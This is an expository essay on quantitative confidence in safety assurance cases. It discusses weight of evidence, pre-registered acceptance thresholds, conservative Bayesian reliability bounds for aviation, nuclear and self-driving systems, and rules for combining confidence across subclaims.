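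The assessor finally signs a judgement. Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, suggests that this judgement should state whether the evidence is sufficient and explain why the assessor's judgement is sound. For instance, the assessor should understand how critical the decision is, have actively looked for doubts, and have identified what evidence could disprove the claim. In the slides, Bloomfield describes calculating probabilities as a way to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict".

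### The case for judgement and the risk of a moving threshold

The main argument for this flexibility is that the estimates are too rough for a sharp cut-off. A rigid threshold would also tempt people to adjust their estimates until the claim passed. If correct systems always pass a set of tests, lowering the estimated pass rate for faulty systems from 12% to 10% raises the weight from 9.2 to 10 decibans, and few experts could justify choosing one pass rate over the other. Nor would a single threshold suit every claim, since priors and stakes differ.

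Assessors who have no stated threshold still use one, and it may be a bad one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an expert who goes from neutral about a claim (a probability of 0.5) to confident (0.9) after seeing the evidence. Keynes's measure is then 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". Yet a claim that starts at 0.5 can't score more than 0.30 on that measure, even if the evidence proves it. By Good's measure the same evidence is worth 9.5 decibans, close to the start of Jeffreys's "strong" band. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably have chosen a different word if they had first worked out what score they wanted from a claim with a prior of 0.5.

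A more serious objection is that an unstated threshold can move to fit the evidence. Suppose a team privately hopes for 10 decibans and gets 5. The tests were expensive, the launch date is close, and 5 decibans still supports the claim, so somebody writes a justification for accepting it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The written justification is a weak safeguard because its author already knows what conclusion it has to support.

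This also removes a threshold's protection against false claims. With a fixed threshold of 10 decibans, a false claim has at most a 10% chance of passing, provided that the likelihoods are right. If the team would settle for 5 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 3, the limit rises to about 32%. The limit depends on the lowest weight that the team would have talked itself into accepting, which nobody can discover afterwards.

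Bloomfield and Rushby's own plan for less critical systems needs a stated threshold too. They want teams to lower their thresholds in a "rational and justifiable manner", and a team can't show how far it has lowered a threshold unless it wrote that threshold down.

A team can meet the objection without a rigid rule by setting a default threshold before it sees the results. It may still accept a claim that falls below the threshold, but it has to record the departure and explain it to someone who can refuse it. The team should also estimate the likelihoods beforehand, since it could otherwise adjust them after seeing the results so that the weight of evidence reaches the threshold.

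### What a threshold record could contain

Bloomfield and Rushby do not prescribe a form for recording a threshold, so the one below is a synthesis. Several entries resemble what the Forensic Science Regulator expects in an expert's report: the competing propositions, the results, the background information, the reasoning and, where necessary, the source of the data. The form adds the date and the approver because thresholds can move. The example uses invented values for the claim about unreachable code.

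| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The program has no unreachable code |
| Counterclaim | The program has some unreachable code |
| Evidence | Full coverage by tests based on the requirements, measured on the executable code |
| Prior | 0.9, from similar programs by the same developers |
| Measure | Good's, in decibans |
| Threshold | A posterior of 99%, which requires at least 10.4 decibans |
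| Reasons for the threshold | Wrongly accepting the claim would cost about 100 times as much as wrongly rejecting it |
| Expected likelihoods | Full coverage has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false |
| Date fixed | Before the tests began |
| Approver | An assessor from outside the development team |
| Value, added after the tests | 12 decibans, giving a posterior of 99.3% |
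| Decision and any departures | Accepted, with no departures |

The expected likelihoods also commit the team to counting a bad result against the claim. If the tests had not reached full coverage, the evidence would have been worth −6.8 decibans and confidence in the claim would have fallen from 90% to about 65%. The developers could still investigate the code that the tests missed, and that investigation would count as new evidence, but they could not dismiss the original result as uninformative.

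If the results already exist, as they often do for a bought component, the team can ask somebody who hasn't seen them to set the threshold and estimate the likelihoods from a description of the tests. If everyone knows the results, the team should record that, and a reviewer can treat the threshold with more suspicion.

The record also makes disagreements easier to settle. A reviewer may think that a program with unreachable code would show full coverage 10% of the time instead of 5%. The weight is then 9 decibans and the posterior is 98.6%, so the reviewer would reject a claim that the team accepted. They disagree about a single number, which they can investigate by planting unreachable code in copies of the program and counting how often the tests still report full coverage.

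## Test and operating records, where weight can be calculated

Most of the likelihoods so far have been estimates, because nobody can calculate how often a faulty program would survive a design review. But when a claim is about how often a system fails, an assessor can use probability theory to calculate the likelihood of a long test or operating record under any assumed failure rate.

A safety case might claim that a reactor's emergency shutdown system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 0.001. If the true pfd is q and the demands are independent, the probability that the system handles n demands without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ.

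### What a run without failures shows

The classical calculation gives the number of demands a system must handle without failure before such a run would be unlikely from a system that only just missed its target. At a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, the chance of no failures falls to 1% after 4,603 demands. Statisticians would then say they have 99% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.001. This means that a system with a higher pfd would have less than a 1% chance of producing such a run, not that the claim has a 99% probability of being true.

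Suppose the team stops after 460 failure-free demands, about a tenth of that number. If the only alternative to a pfd of 0.001 is 0.01, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.99)⁴⁶⁰, which is about 64, or 18 decibans. If the alternative is 0.0011, the ratio is only 1.05, or 0.2 decibans. Getting 10 decibans of evidence for 0.001 over 0.0011 would take about 23,000 failure-free demands.

The counterclaim, that the pfd is above 0.001, covers both of these alternatives and every other value up to 1. Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite. Its likelihood is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all those values, weighted by how probable the assessor thinks each would be if the claim were false. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the pfd is 0.001 if the claim is true, and either 0.01 or 0.0011 if it is false:

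| Probability of 0.01 if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio after 460 demands | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64 | 18.1 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 0% | 1.05 | 0.2 |

The same 460 tests can provide almost no evidence or 18 decibans, depending on which failure rates are compared, and the choice of rates can't be made from the test record. A team can narrow the range by deciding which failure rates would be too high to accept. If it would accept 0.0011 but not 0.002, it can compare 0.001 with 0.002, which gives 10 decibans after about 2,300 demands.

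An assessor who avoids the choice by treating every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely gets a misleadingly high weight. The weight from 460 demands is about 28 decibans, because most of the counterclaim's probability is on systems that fail often. But the assessor's confidence in the claim started at 0.1%, so this evidence raises it to only 37%. Reaching 99% takes 4,602 demands, almost the same number as in the classical calculation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) similarly concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less test driving for automated vehicles.

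### The least favourable prior

An assessor needs a prior for the pfd to average over the counterclaim, but experts have little to base one on. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that people who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, soon find out whether they were right. Experts on critical software see few systems and rarely learn their true failure rates.

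Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state only the parts of a prior they are willing to defend, such as 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, instead of a complete prior. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those statements and reports the result for the least favourable one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an early version of this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

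Let p be the assessor's confidence that the system has no relevant fault, and q its probability of failure on each demand if it has one. A system without such a fault never fails in the relevant way, so the probability of surviving n demands is

P(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. With p = 0.9, the system therefore has at least a 90% chance of surviving its whole life, however long that is. To get the same assurance over 10,000 demands from a pfd limit, engineers would have to show that the pfd was no more than about 0.00001.

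If the system has already survived some demands, its chance of surviving the future ones is P(past + future) / P(past). This still depends on q, which the assessor has not stated. Suppose p is 0.9, the system has passed 1,000 tests, and it will face another 1,000 demands:

| q, if the system is faulty | Chance that a faulty system passes the tests | Probability that the system is faulty after passing | Risk of failure in the next 1,000 demands |
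|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 0.00072 | 49% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

A very unreliable system would have failed already, and a system that hardly ever fails will probably survive the next 1,000 demands too. The worst case is a failure rate in between, about one in 1,400 demands. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the remaining 10% of probability over several failure rates can't make the predicted chance of survival lower than putting all of it on the worst one. The analyst can therefore give the system at least a 97.4% chance of surviving.

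When the numbers are large, the worst case depends only on p and on how many future demands there are for each past one:

| Future demands for each past demand | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 60.3% | 92.9% | 99.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the result by saying that, for p above 0.9, the chance of survival is well above p if past failure-free demands exceed a tenth of the total. In the last row of the table, past demands are exactly a tenth of the total. With p = 0.9, the risk of failure falls from 10% to about 7%, so "well above" is generous. They also say that if somebody is 95% confident that a system has no critical fault and sees it run for n hours without failure, they are likely to see another 10n hours without failure. That is true, but this person already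 had at least a 95% chance of seeing no failures over any period, and the n hours raise the worst case for the next 10n hours only to 96.4%.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn against priors that merely look cautious. An assessor might assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any pfd from 0 to 1, so that on average it fails half the time. In the example with 1,000 past and 1,000 future demands, this prior gives a risk of failure of about 1 in 18,000, compared with 1 in 38 in the worst case. Under this assumption, faulty systems are so unreliable that almost any successful testing seems to rule them out.

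A prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. If a faulty system might fail too rarely for any test to catch the fault, the tests provide 0 decibans of evidence in the least favourable case that the system has no fault. For the value of q that gives the worst prediction of future survival, the same tests provide about 3 decibans. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore tell assessors not to use the worst case for future survival to calculate the probability that the system is free of faults. A team that uses their method needs a threshold for predicted survival instead of one for weight.

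### The billion-hour target

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as so unlikely that nobody expects the failure to happen during the total operational life of all airplanes of one type. Engineers usually translate this into a probability, for each kind of catastrophic failure, of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this number comes from dividing an overall target of less than one accident in ten million hours among an assumed 100 kinds of failure that could cause one.

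No feasible test could show that a system meets this target. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system runs for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a test running 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century. Reaching 99% confidence by the classical calculation would take 4.6 times as long.

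A test of realistic length provides hardly any weight. After 10,000 hours without failure, the likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour against 10⁻⁶, a rate a thousand times higher, is 1.01, or 0.04 decibans. Even against a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the weight is only 4.3 decibans.

The FAA's guidance treats numerical analysis as a supplement to engineering judgement. For design faults, including those in software, Western aviation regulators check that developers followed demanding practices and don't ask for statistical proof. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the British nuclear regulator does ask for statistical testing as part of the argument, but usually for systems with much more modest targets.

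### How certification could succeed anyway

Bloomfield and Rushby think that aircraft certification works because engineers have good reason, before they test a system, to believe it has no critical faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed this explanation with the survival formula above. In this explanation, further assurance work makes engineers more confident that the software is free of faults, and this confidence limits the probability of failure.

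The probability of failure on a single demand is (1 − p) × q, where p is the probability that the system has no faults and q is the probability that it fails if it has any. Bloomfield and Rushby say that early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that a protection system was faulty, setting p to 0, and relied on tests to show that q was below 0.001. If the regulators had accepted 90% confidence that there were no faults, tests showing that q was below 0.01 would have been enough. Aviation regulators seem to assume instead that a faulty system will fail, which sets q to 1. To meet the target of 10⁻⁹, p would then have to be at least 0.999999999, a level of confidence no engineer could justify.

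Bloomfield and Rushby therefore return to the requirement behind the number, which is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the life of the fleet. If this means that the probability of no such failure must be at least 90%, then p = 0.9 is enough for a fleet of any size. But a regulator who certifies ten types of aircraft at that level should expect one of them to have a critical fault. Passengers on that type also need some assurance that the fault will rarely cause a failure, which has to come from testing and operation.

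The fleet may make 100 million to a billion flights, whereas flight tests provide perhaps 1,000. The manufacturer would need at least ten million test flights to reach a tenth of the fleet's total. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that on the first day regulators need assurance only for the first few months, when few aircraft are in service, rather than for the whole life of the fleet. If nothing goes wrong, those flights support assurance for a longer period with more aircraft, and so on.

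Five tenfold steps take the total from 1,000 flights to 100 million. With p = 0.9, the worst-case chance of getting through each step without a failure is 92.9%. This is the same for every step because it depends only on the ratio of future to past flights. The chance of the system ever failing is at most 10%, not the 35% given by adding the risks of the five steps, because the system has at least a 90% chance of having no fault at all.

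On this account, certification could succeed without impossible amounts of testing, but only if p is about 0.9 or more. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems meeting a given group of objectives would ever fail from the kind of fault those objectives address. They also suggested counting systems that had run in service without such failures. They acknowledged weaknesses in both approaches. A system that has never failed may still contain a fault, so the count can't measure p directly.

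Aircraft might also be safe for other reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that flight controls repeat their calculations many times a second, so the next few cycles often correct a small error. They also mention that backup systems can hide faults as well as failures. Airlines report incidents, investigators find the causes, and regulators order repairs. These safeguards could produce the good safety record even if many systems had faults, so the record is not evidence that p is as high as 0.9.

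The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a difficult case for this account. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Boeing did not follow established safety requirements and that FAA oversight was weak, so the crashes show only that certification needs a genuine safety culture. But before an accident, assessors don't know for certain whether a manufacturer has such a culture, so their value of p should account for the possibility that it doesn't.

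Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX as a reminder that official safety claims are sometimes badly wrong. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that the probability of an accident is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and certain that it is no more than 10⁻³. The limit they can defend for the next flight is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

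This is ten thousand times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. More analysis to support a claim of 10⁻¹⁰ would make no practical difference unless it also made the assessors more confident. Safe operation lowers the limit slowly. Assessors who are 80% confident in a limit of 10⁻⁵ need about 1,000 accident-free demands before they can defend an expected probability of 10⁻⁴.

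### Extending confidence by stages

Bishop and colleagues (2022) turn gradual deployment into a method for deciding how quickly a fleet of self-driving vehicles can grow. An operator chooses an acceptable risk, such as a 5% chance of any accident caused by the vehicles' design, and calculates how much more the fleet can operate without exceeding it. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon. With p = 0.92, the horizon for a 5% risk is about five times the accident-free operation so far.

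If the number of vehicles stays the same, two months of safe driving cover the next ten. A growing fleet uses up that horizon faster. In one of the paper's examples, an operator runs 5 vehicles in a mine or factory for two years, a total of 120 vehicle-months. The horizon is then 600 vehicle-months, which would last ten years with the same 5 vehicles. If the operator adds 10 vehicles a month, it lasts about 10 months. Adding 3 a month for the first year before increasing to 10 keeps the horizon above 15 months.

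The method suits simple vehicles in controlled places better than cars on public roads. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this to 69 million miles, but only if assessors are already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers.

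Nobody can plausibly claim a 90% chance that a self-driving car has no dangerous fault, since so much of its behaviour comes from machine learning. Assessors can instead claim that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is probably below some small value. But in the worst case the pfd equals that value, so if they choose 0.001, even a billion safe demands can't justify predicting a lower pfd.

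If the design causes even one accident, the probability that the system has no faults also falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic, because engineers would normally withdraw a supposedly faultless system after such an accident and investigate. Bishop and colleagues accept that even an acceptably safe fleet of cars will eventually have accidents, and that their method doesn't yet cover the period when only a few have happened.

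### Changed conditions and missed failures

These calculations all assume that the future resembles the past. After a software update, the existing operating record describes a different system, and testing a vehicle only in summer provides little evidence of how it handles ice. Teams often either reuse the whole record or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for an approach between these two.

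Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a self-driving vehicle that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer, and 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The claim is that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They find that 1,000 winter scenarios without failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

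They also report that adding 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 summer ones raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. Both figures seem too high, because the following prior meets all of their conditions and gives 82.7% and 84.7%:

| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
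| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 |

The third row shows why the winter record helps so little. A vehicle that is perfect in winter but too unreliable in summer would produce the same winter record as a good one.

Demands may also not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Suppose a system has a pfd of 0.002 and its failures come in blocks of 100 consecutive demands, perhaps because some condition lasts that long. It has a 91% chance of completing 46 blocks, or 4,600 demands, without failure. If the failures were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao let assessors state how much they doubt independence and include that doubt in the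 worst case.

Operating records also depend on someone noticing the failures. When a self-driving car's safety monitor brakes, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to simulate it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that engineers can tell whether each decision was correct. Even then, they find that if the log gives only the total number of wrong decisions, without separating false alarms from missed dangers, attempts to use it cautiously can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

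Undetected failures reduce the weight of a clean record. In the comparison between pfds of 0.001 and 0.01, 460 demands without failure provided 18 decibans. If the engineers notice only one failure in ten, a system with a pfd of 0.01 appears to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the same record provides 1.8 decibans.

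## From accepted evidence to confidence in the whole case

Once a team has accepted the evidence for each claim, it still has to work out how confident to be in the claim at the top of the case. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby use the confirmation measure to check that the evidence distinguishes a claim from its counterclaim. They then take the posterior probability, not the confirmation measure, as their confidence in that claim and carry it up the argument.

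In the invented threshold record for unreachable code, the evidence measured 12 decibans and the posterior was 99.3%. At 12 decibans, the evidence is strong enough to accept, but only the 99.3% is used in later calculations. Decibans can be added only when the evidence bears on the same claim, so twenty claims with 10 decibans each do not give the top claim 200 decibans.

An accepted claim therefore counts as true in the logical argument and as 99.3% probable in the confidence calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the logical and probabilistic valuations, and they calculate the second only for cases that are already sound.

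### The cost of treating probable claims as true

If a case rests on 20 independent claims, each with a posterior probability of 95%, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Assessors may have accepted every claim and judged the argument sound, but the odds are nearly 2 to 1 that at least one claim is false. Even if each claim has a posterior probability of 99.3%, the probability that all 20 are true is only 87%.

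A false premise removes part of the reason for believing that the system is safe, but the top claim may still be true. For example, a program assumed to have no unreachable code may contain some, but this code may be harmless because it never runs.

The figure of 0.36 also assumes that the 20 claims are independent. If they are always true or false together, the probability that all are true is 95%. If no two of them can be false at once, the probability is zero, because the claims' 5% chances of being false add up to 100%.

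### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have studied this problem since 1961, when Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 99.9%, so anyone who accepts every claim with a probability above 99% should accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery leads to the same contradiction.

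David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is closer to a safety case. An author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs, including the one in the preface, is reasonable, but they can't all be true. A safety team is in the same position if it has good evidence for every premise and knows that most large cases contain errors.

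Requiring a minimum weight of evidence avoids the lottery paradox. Someone who knows only how the lottery works has no further evidence about ticket 7, so the claim that it will lose has a high prior probability but zero weight, and so it isn't accepted. The requirement doesn't avoid the preface paradox, because the book's author has strong evidence for each statement.

Kyburg answered that a person may accept each of several claims without accepting all of them together. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't work for a safety case, because a deductive step needs all its subclaims to be true at once. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. This also avoids the paradox, but it leaves no accepted premises for a sound argument.

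L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance suits Assurance 2.0 better. For Cohen, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, as a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. A safety team can likewise reason as if a claim were true, but it must separately record how probable the claim is, or it will forget that its premises are uncertain.

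### Leitgeb's stability theory

*The Stability Theory of Belief* (Hannes Leitgeb, 2014) lets people combine their beliefs but makes it harder to believe something. All of a person's beliefs must follow from a single proposition, W. The probability of W must be above some threshold, such as one half, and stay above it if the person learns anything consistent with W. The beliefs therefore can't contradict one another, and the probability that they are all true is above the threshold.

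In the lottery, let W be the proposition that ticket 7 will lose. Somebody might learn that the winner is ticket 7 or ticket 8. This is consistent with W but lowers its probability to exactly one half, so W fails the test. Any other proposition that rules out some tickets fails the same way, so the person may believe only that some ticket will win.

Leitgeb's test resembles the requirement that a safety case be indefeasible, because both depend on whether new information could change the conclusion. Under the test, an assessor who gave each of 20 independent claims a probability of 95% could not believe that all of them were true, because their joint probability is only 36%. Each claim would need a probability above 96.6% for the joint probability to exceed one half. A safety team would presumably want a much higher threshold than one half.

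A drawback is that what a person may believe depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. Someone who considers only whether ticket 7 will win or lose may believe that it will lose, but has to give up that belief when they consider every ticket separately. An assessor could likewise accept a claim at 95% when examining it alone, but not when examining all 20 claims together. This is a good reason to set thresholds with the whole case in mind.

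### Six rules for three subclaims

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the rule for combining confidence according to why a claim has several subclaims. They compare the rules for three subclaims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | The parent needs every subclaim; nothing assumed about how they are related |
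| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The parent needs every subclaim, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The parent needs every subclaim, and each builds on the ones before |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each subclaim covers a separate, equally important part of the possibilities |
| Largest value | 0.90 | 0.90 | Each subclaim supports the whole parent claim, and their coverage overlaps completely |
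| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Each subclaim supports the whole parent claim, and the doubts are independent |

In the conditional chain, 0.89 is the probability of the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the probability of the third if the first two are true. The last two rules apply when several lines of evidence, such as testing and static analysis, support one claim. Taking the largest value is the cautious choice when a team can't show that the lines of evidence are independent.

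If the parts covered by the subclaims differ in importance, the team can use a weighted average. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in the side-claim that the division is complete gives 89.6%.

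Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum of doubts and the product, but no longer do so for general use. Under both rules, confidence falls at each higher level, so it always comes out very low for the top claim of a large case. The shape of the argument also makes little difference. With the product rule, 20 premises at 99% give 82% however the team arranges them, even if some back up others. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest both rules as a supplementary check, because a low result can draw attention to weak or numerous subclaims.

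The same three estimates can give results from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the rule, so the choice of rule can matter more than the estimates. A team should use the structure of the argument to justify the rule for each step, before it sees which rule gives the highest number.

### What an average measures

Twenty claims that are each 95% likely to be true have an average probability of 95%, but if they are independent, the probability that they are all true is only 36%.

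Suppose a delivery robot works in 20 buildings, and the team is 95% confident that it is safe in each one. If the robot's next job is equally likely to be in any of them, there is a 95% chance that it will be safe there. If the 20 claims are independent, the chance that the robot is safe in every building is 36%. That chance could be higher if the claims were related, but never higher than the confidence in the weakest claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the average of 0.85 is above the weakest subclaim's 0.80, so the average can't be the probability that all three subclaims are true.

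A safety case usually claims that the team has dealt with all of the hazards, so one missed hazard makes the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby deliberately assess logic and confidence separately. The logic requires every subclaim to be true, while the confidence calculation measures how much of the concern about the parent claim the subclaims remove. A team that reports an average should explain that it measures the concern removed, or readers will probably take it for the chance that nothing in the argument is wrong.

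Their testing example shows how large the difference can be. They are 99% confident in the specification, 97% in the test results and 92% in the test oracle. The average gives 96% confidence that the software is correct, but the probability that all three are correct is between 88% and 92%. The software could still be correct with a bad oracle, so 96% is possible, but the average is a poor reason to believe it. The three also depend on one another, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby built their testing network.

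### Working back from a target for the whole case

To decide how much evidence each claim needs, a team can run these calculations in reverse. It first needs a target for the whole case, which it can get from a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby call "chain of confidence" reasoning:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

P is the team's confidence that the argument is correct. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in a million if the argument is correct and 1 in 1,000 if it is not. To keep the overall chance at 1 in 20,000, the team needs P to be about 95%.

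If the top claim needs every subclaim, the sum of doubts leaves 5 percentage points of doubt to share among them. With equal shares, the required posterior and weight for each claim are:

| Number of claims | Posterior for each | Decibans from a prior of 0.9 | Decibans from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 99% | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 16.5 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 99.95% | 23.5 | 33.0 |

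Each doubling of the number of claims adds about 3 decibans to the weight that every claim needs. Assuming that the claims are independent barely lowers this requirement, because the product rule still requires 99.74% confidence in each of 20 claims. If a 1% chance of a broken oracle limits tests to 20 decibans, tests alone could not meet the threshold for a case with 100 claims.

The shares of doubt need not be equal. A team could allow 2 points for the hardest of 20 claims and divide the other 3 points among the remaining 19, at about 0.16 points each. Doubt about side-claims counts toward the same 5 points. If the subclaims instead cover separate situations, so that the average applies, each claim needs only 95% confidence.

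*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute values for higher-level claims and recommend using them only for comparison. A team can therefore use a budget of doubt to find which claims need more evidence, but it shouldn't treat the resulting 95% as a measurement.

### Recording ignorance as well as doubt

Dempster–Shafer theory lets people represent ignorance by leaving some of their belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with a noisy sensor that watches a traffic light. Suppose an observer assigns 0.5 to red, 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.2 to "any colour". Belief in yellow is 0, because nothing is assigned to yellow alone. The plausibility of yellow is 0.5, the sum of the 0.3 and 0.2 assigned to options that include yellow.

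Audun Jøsang's opinion triangle uses three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply Jøsang's method to whole safety arguments. With r items of evidence for a claim and s against it, they usually calculate

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

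uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With 49 items on each side, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. Both opinions correspond to a probability of 50% if the assessor starts at even odds, but they are different points in the triangle. The formula only counts items, so eight passes give a belief of 0.8 even if a faulty system would also have passed, unless the assessor considers that possibility before counting them.

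Herd and colleagues also ask for two opinions about each step, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. In terms of ordinary probabilities, suppose a premise is 90% probable, and the conclusion is 95% probable if the premise is true and 50% if it is false. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. Multiplying only 0.9 by 0.95, as Bloomfield and Rushby would, gives 85.5%.

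Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods may be reasonable for weighing evidence but don't suit the reasoning inside a sound argument. They point out that critics have questioned Dempster's rule for combining evidence and researchers have proposed many alternatives. They also think such methods are meant to judge an argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength all at once.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

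*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines 12 methods. Five use Bayesian belief networks and four use Dempster–Shafer theory. The other three use the opinion triangle, a related approach called evidential reasoning, and weighted averages, respectively. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible.

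They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for the purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore go further than the study when they say that all of the methods can give implausible results.

Graydon and Holloway give a counterexample to a Dempster–Shafer method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, which averages confidence across hazards. A system has 21 hazards, and the evidence for each scores about 0.8 for sufficiency. The claim that the team has dealt with all the hazards then scores 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so its evidence scores 0.05. The overall score falls only to 0.765, and the argument is still acceptable under the method.

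Graydon and Holloway then merge 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score falls to 0.079 and the argument becomes unacceptable, but they mistakenly divided the total for three hazards by 21 instead of 3. The correct score is 0.555, with an uncertainty of only 0.07, so the method would probably still accept the argument. The example still shows that the score depends on how the team counts its hazards, though less than they thought.

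Graydon and Holloway apply a method by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, which takes its inputs from the opinion triangle, to an example with 20 hazards. They assign certainty that the team has dealt with four of the hazards, very high confidence for 13 and high confidence for three. The method then gives very low confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway call this implausible, but small doubts about 20 independent claims can add up to a large one. A more serious problem is that the method gives the same rating when there is very low confidence that the team has dealt with one hazard and certainty about the other 19, so a reader can't tell from the rating which problem the case has.

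Only two of the 12 methods had any empirical support. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess simple arguments. The students' answers typically differed from the method's by roughly one category on a verbal scale, about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier answers. But Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set up the method. The support for the other method came from 21 safety experts who had only watched a presentation about it. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

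### Judging soundness first

In a 2026 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method avoids these counterexamples because they calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. No assessor would accept a claim whose evidence scored 0.05, so the argument would fail before anyone averaged the scores.

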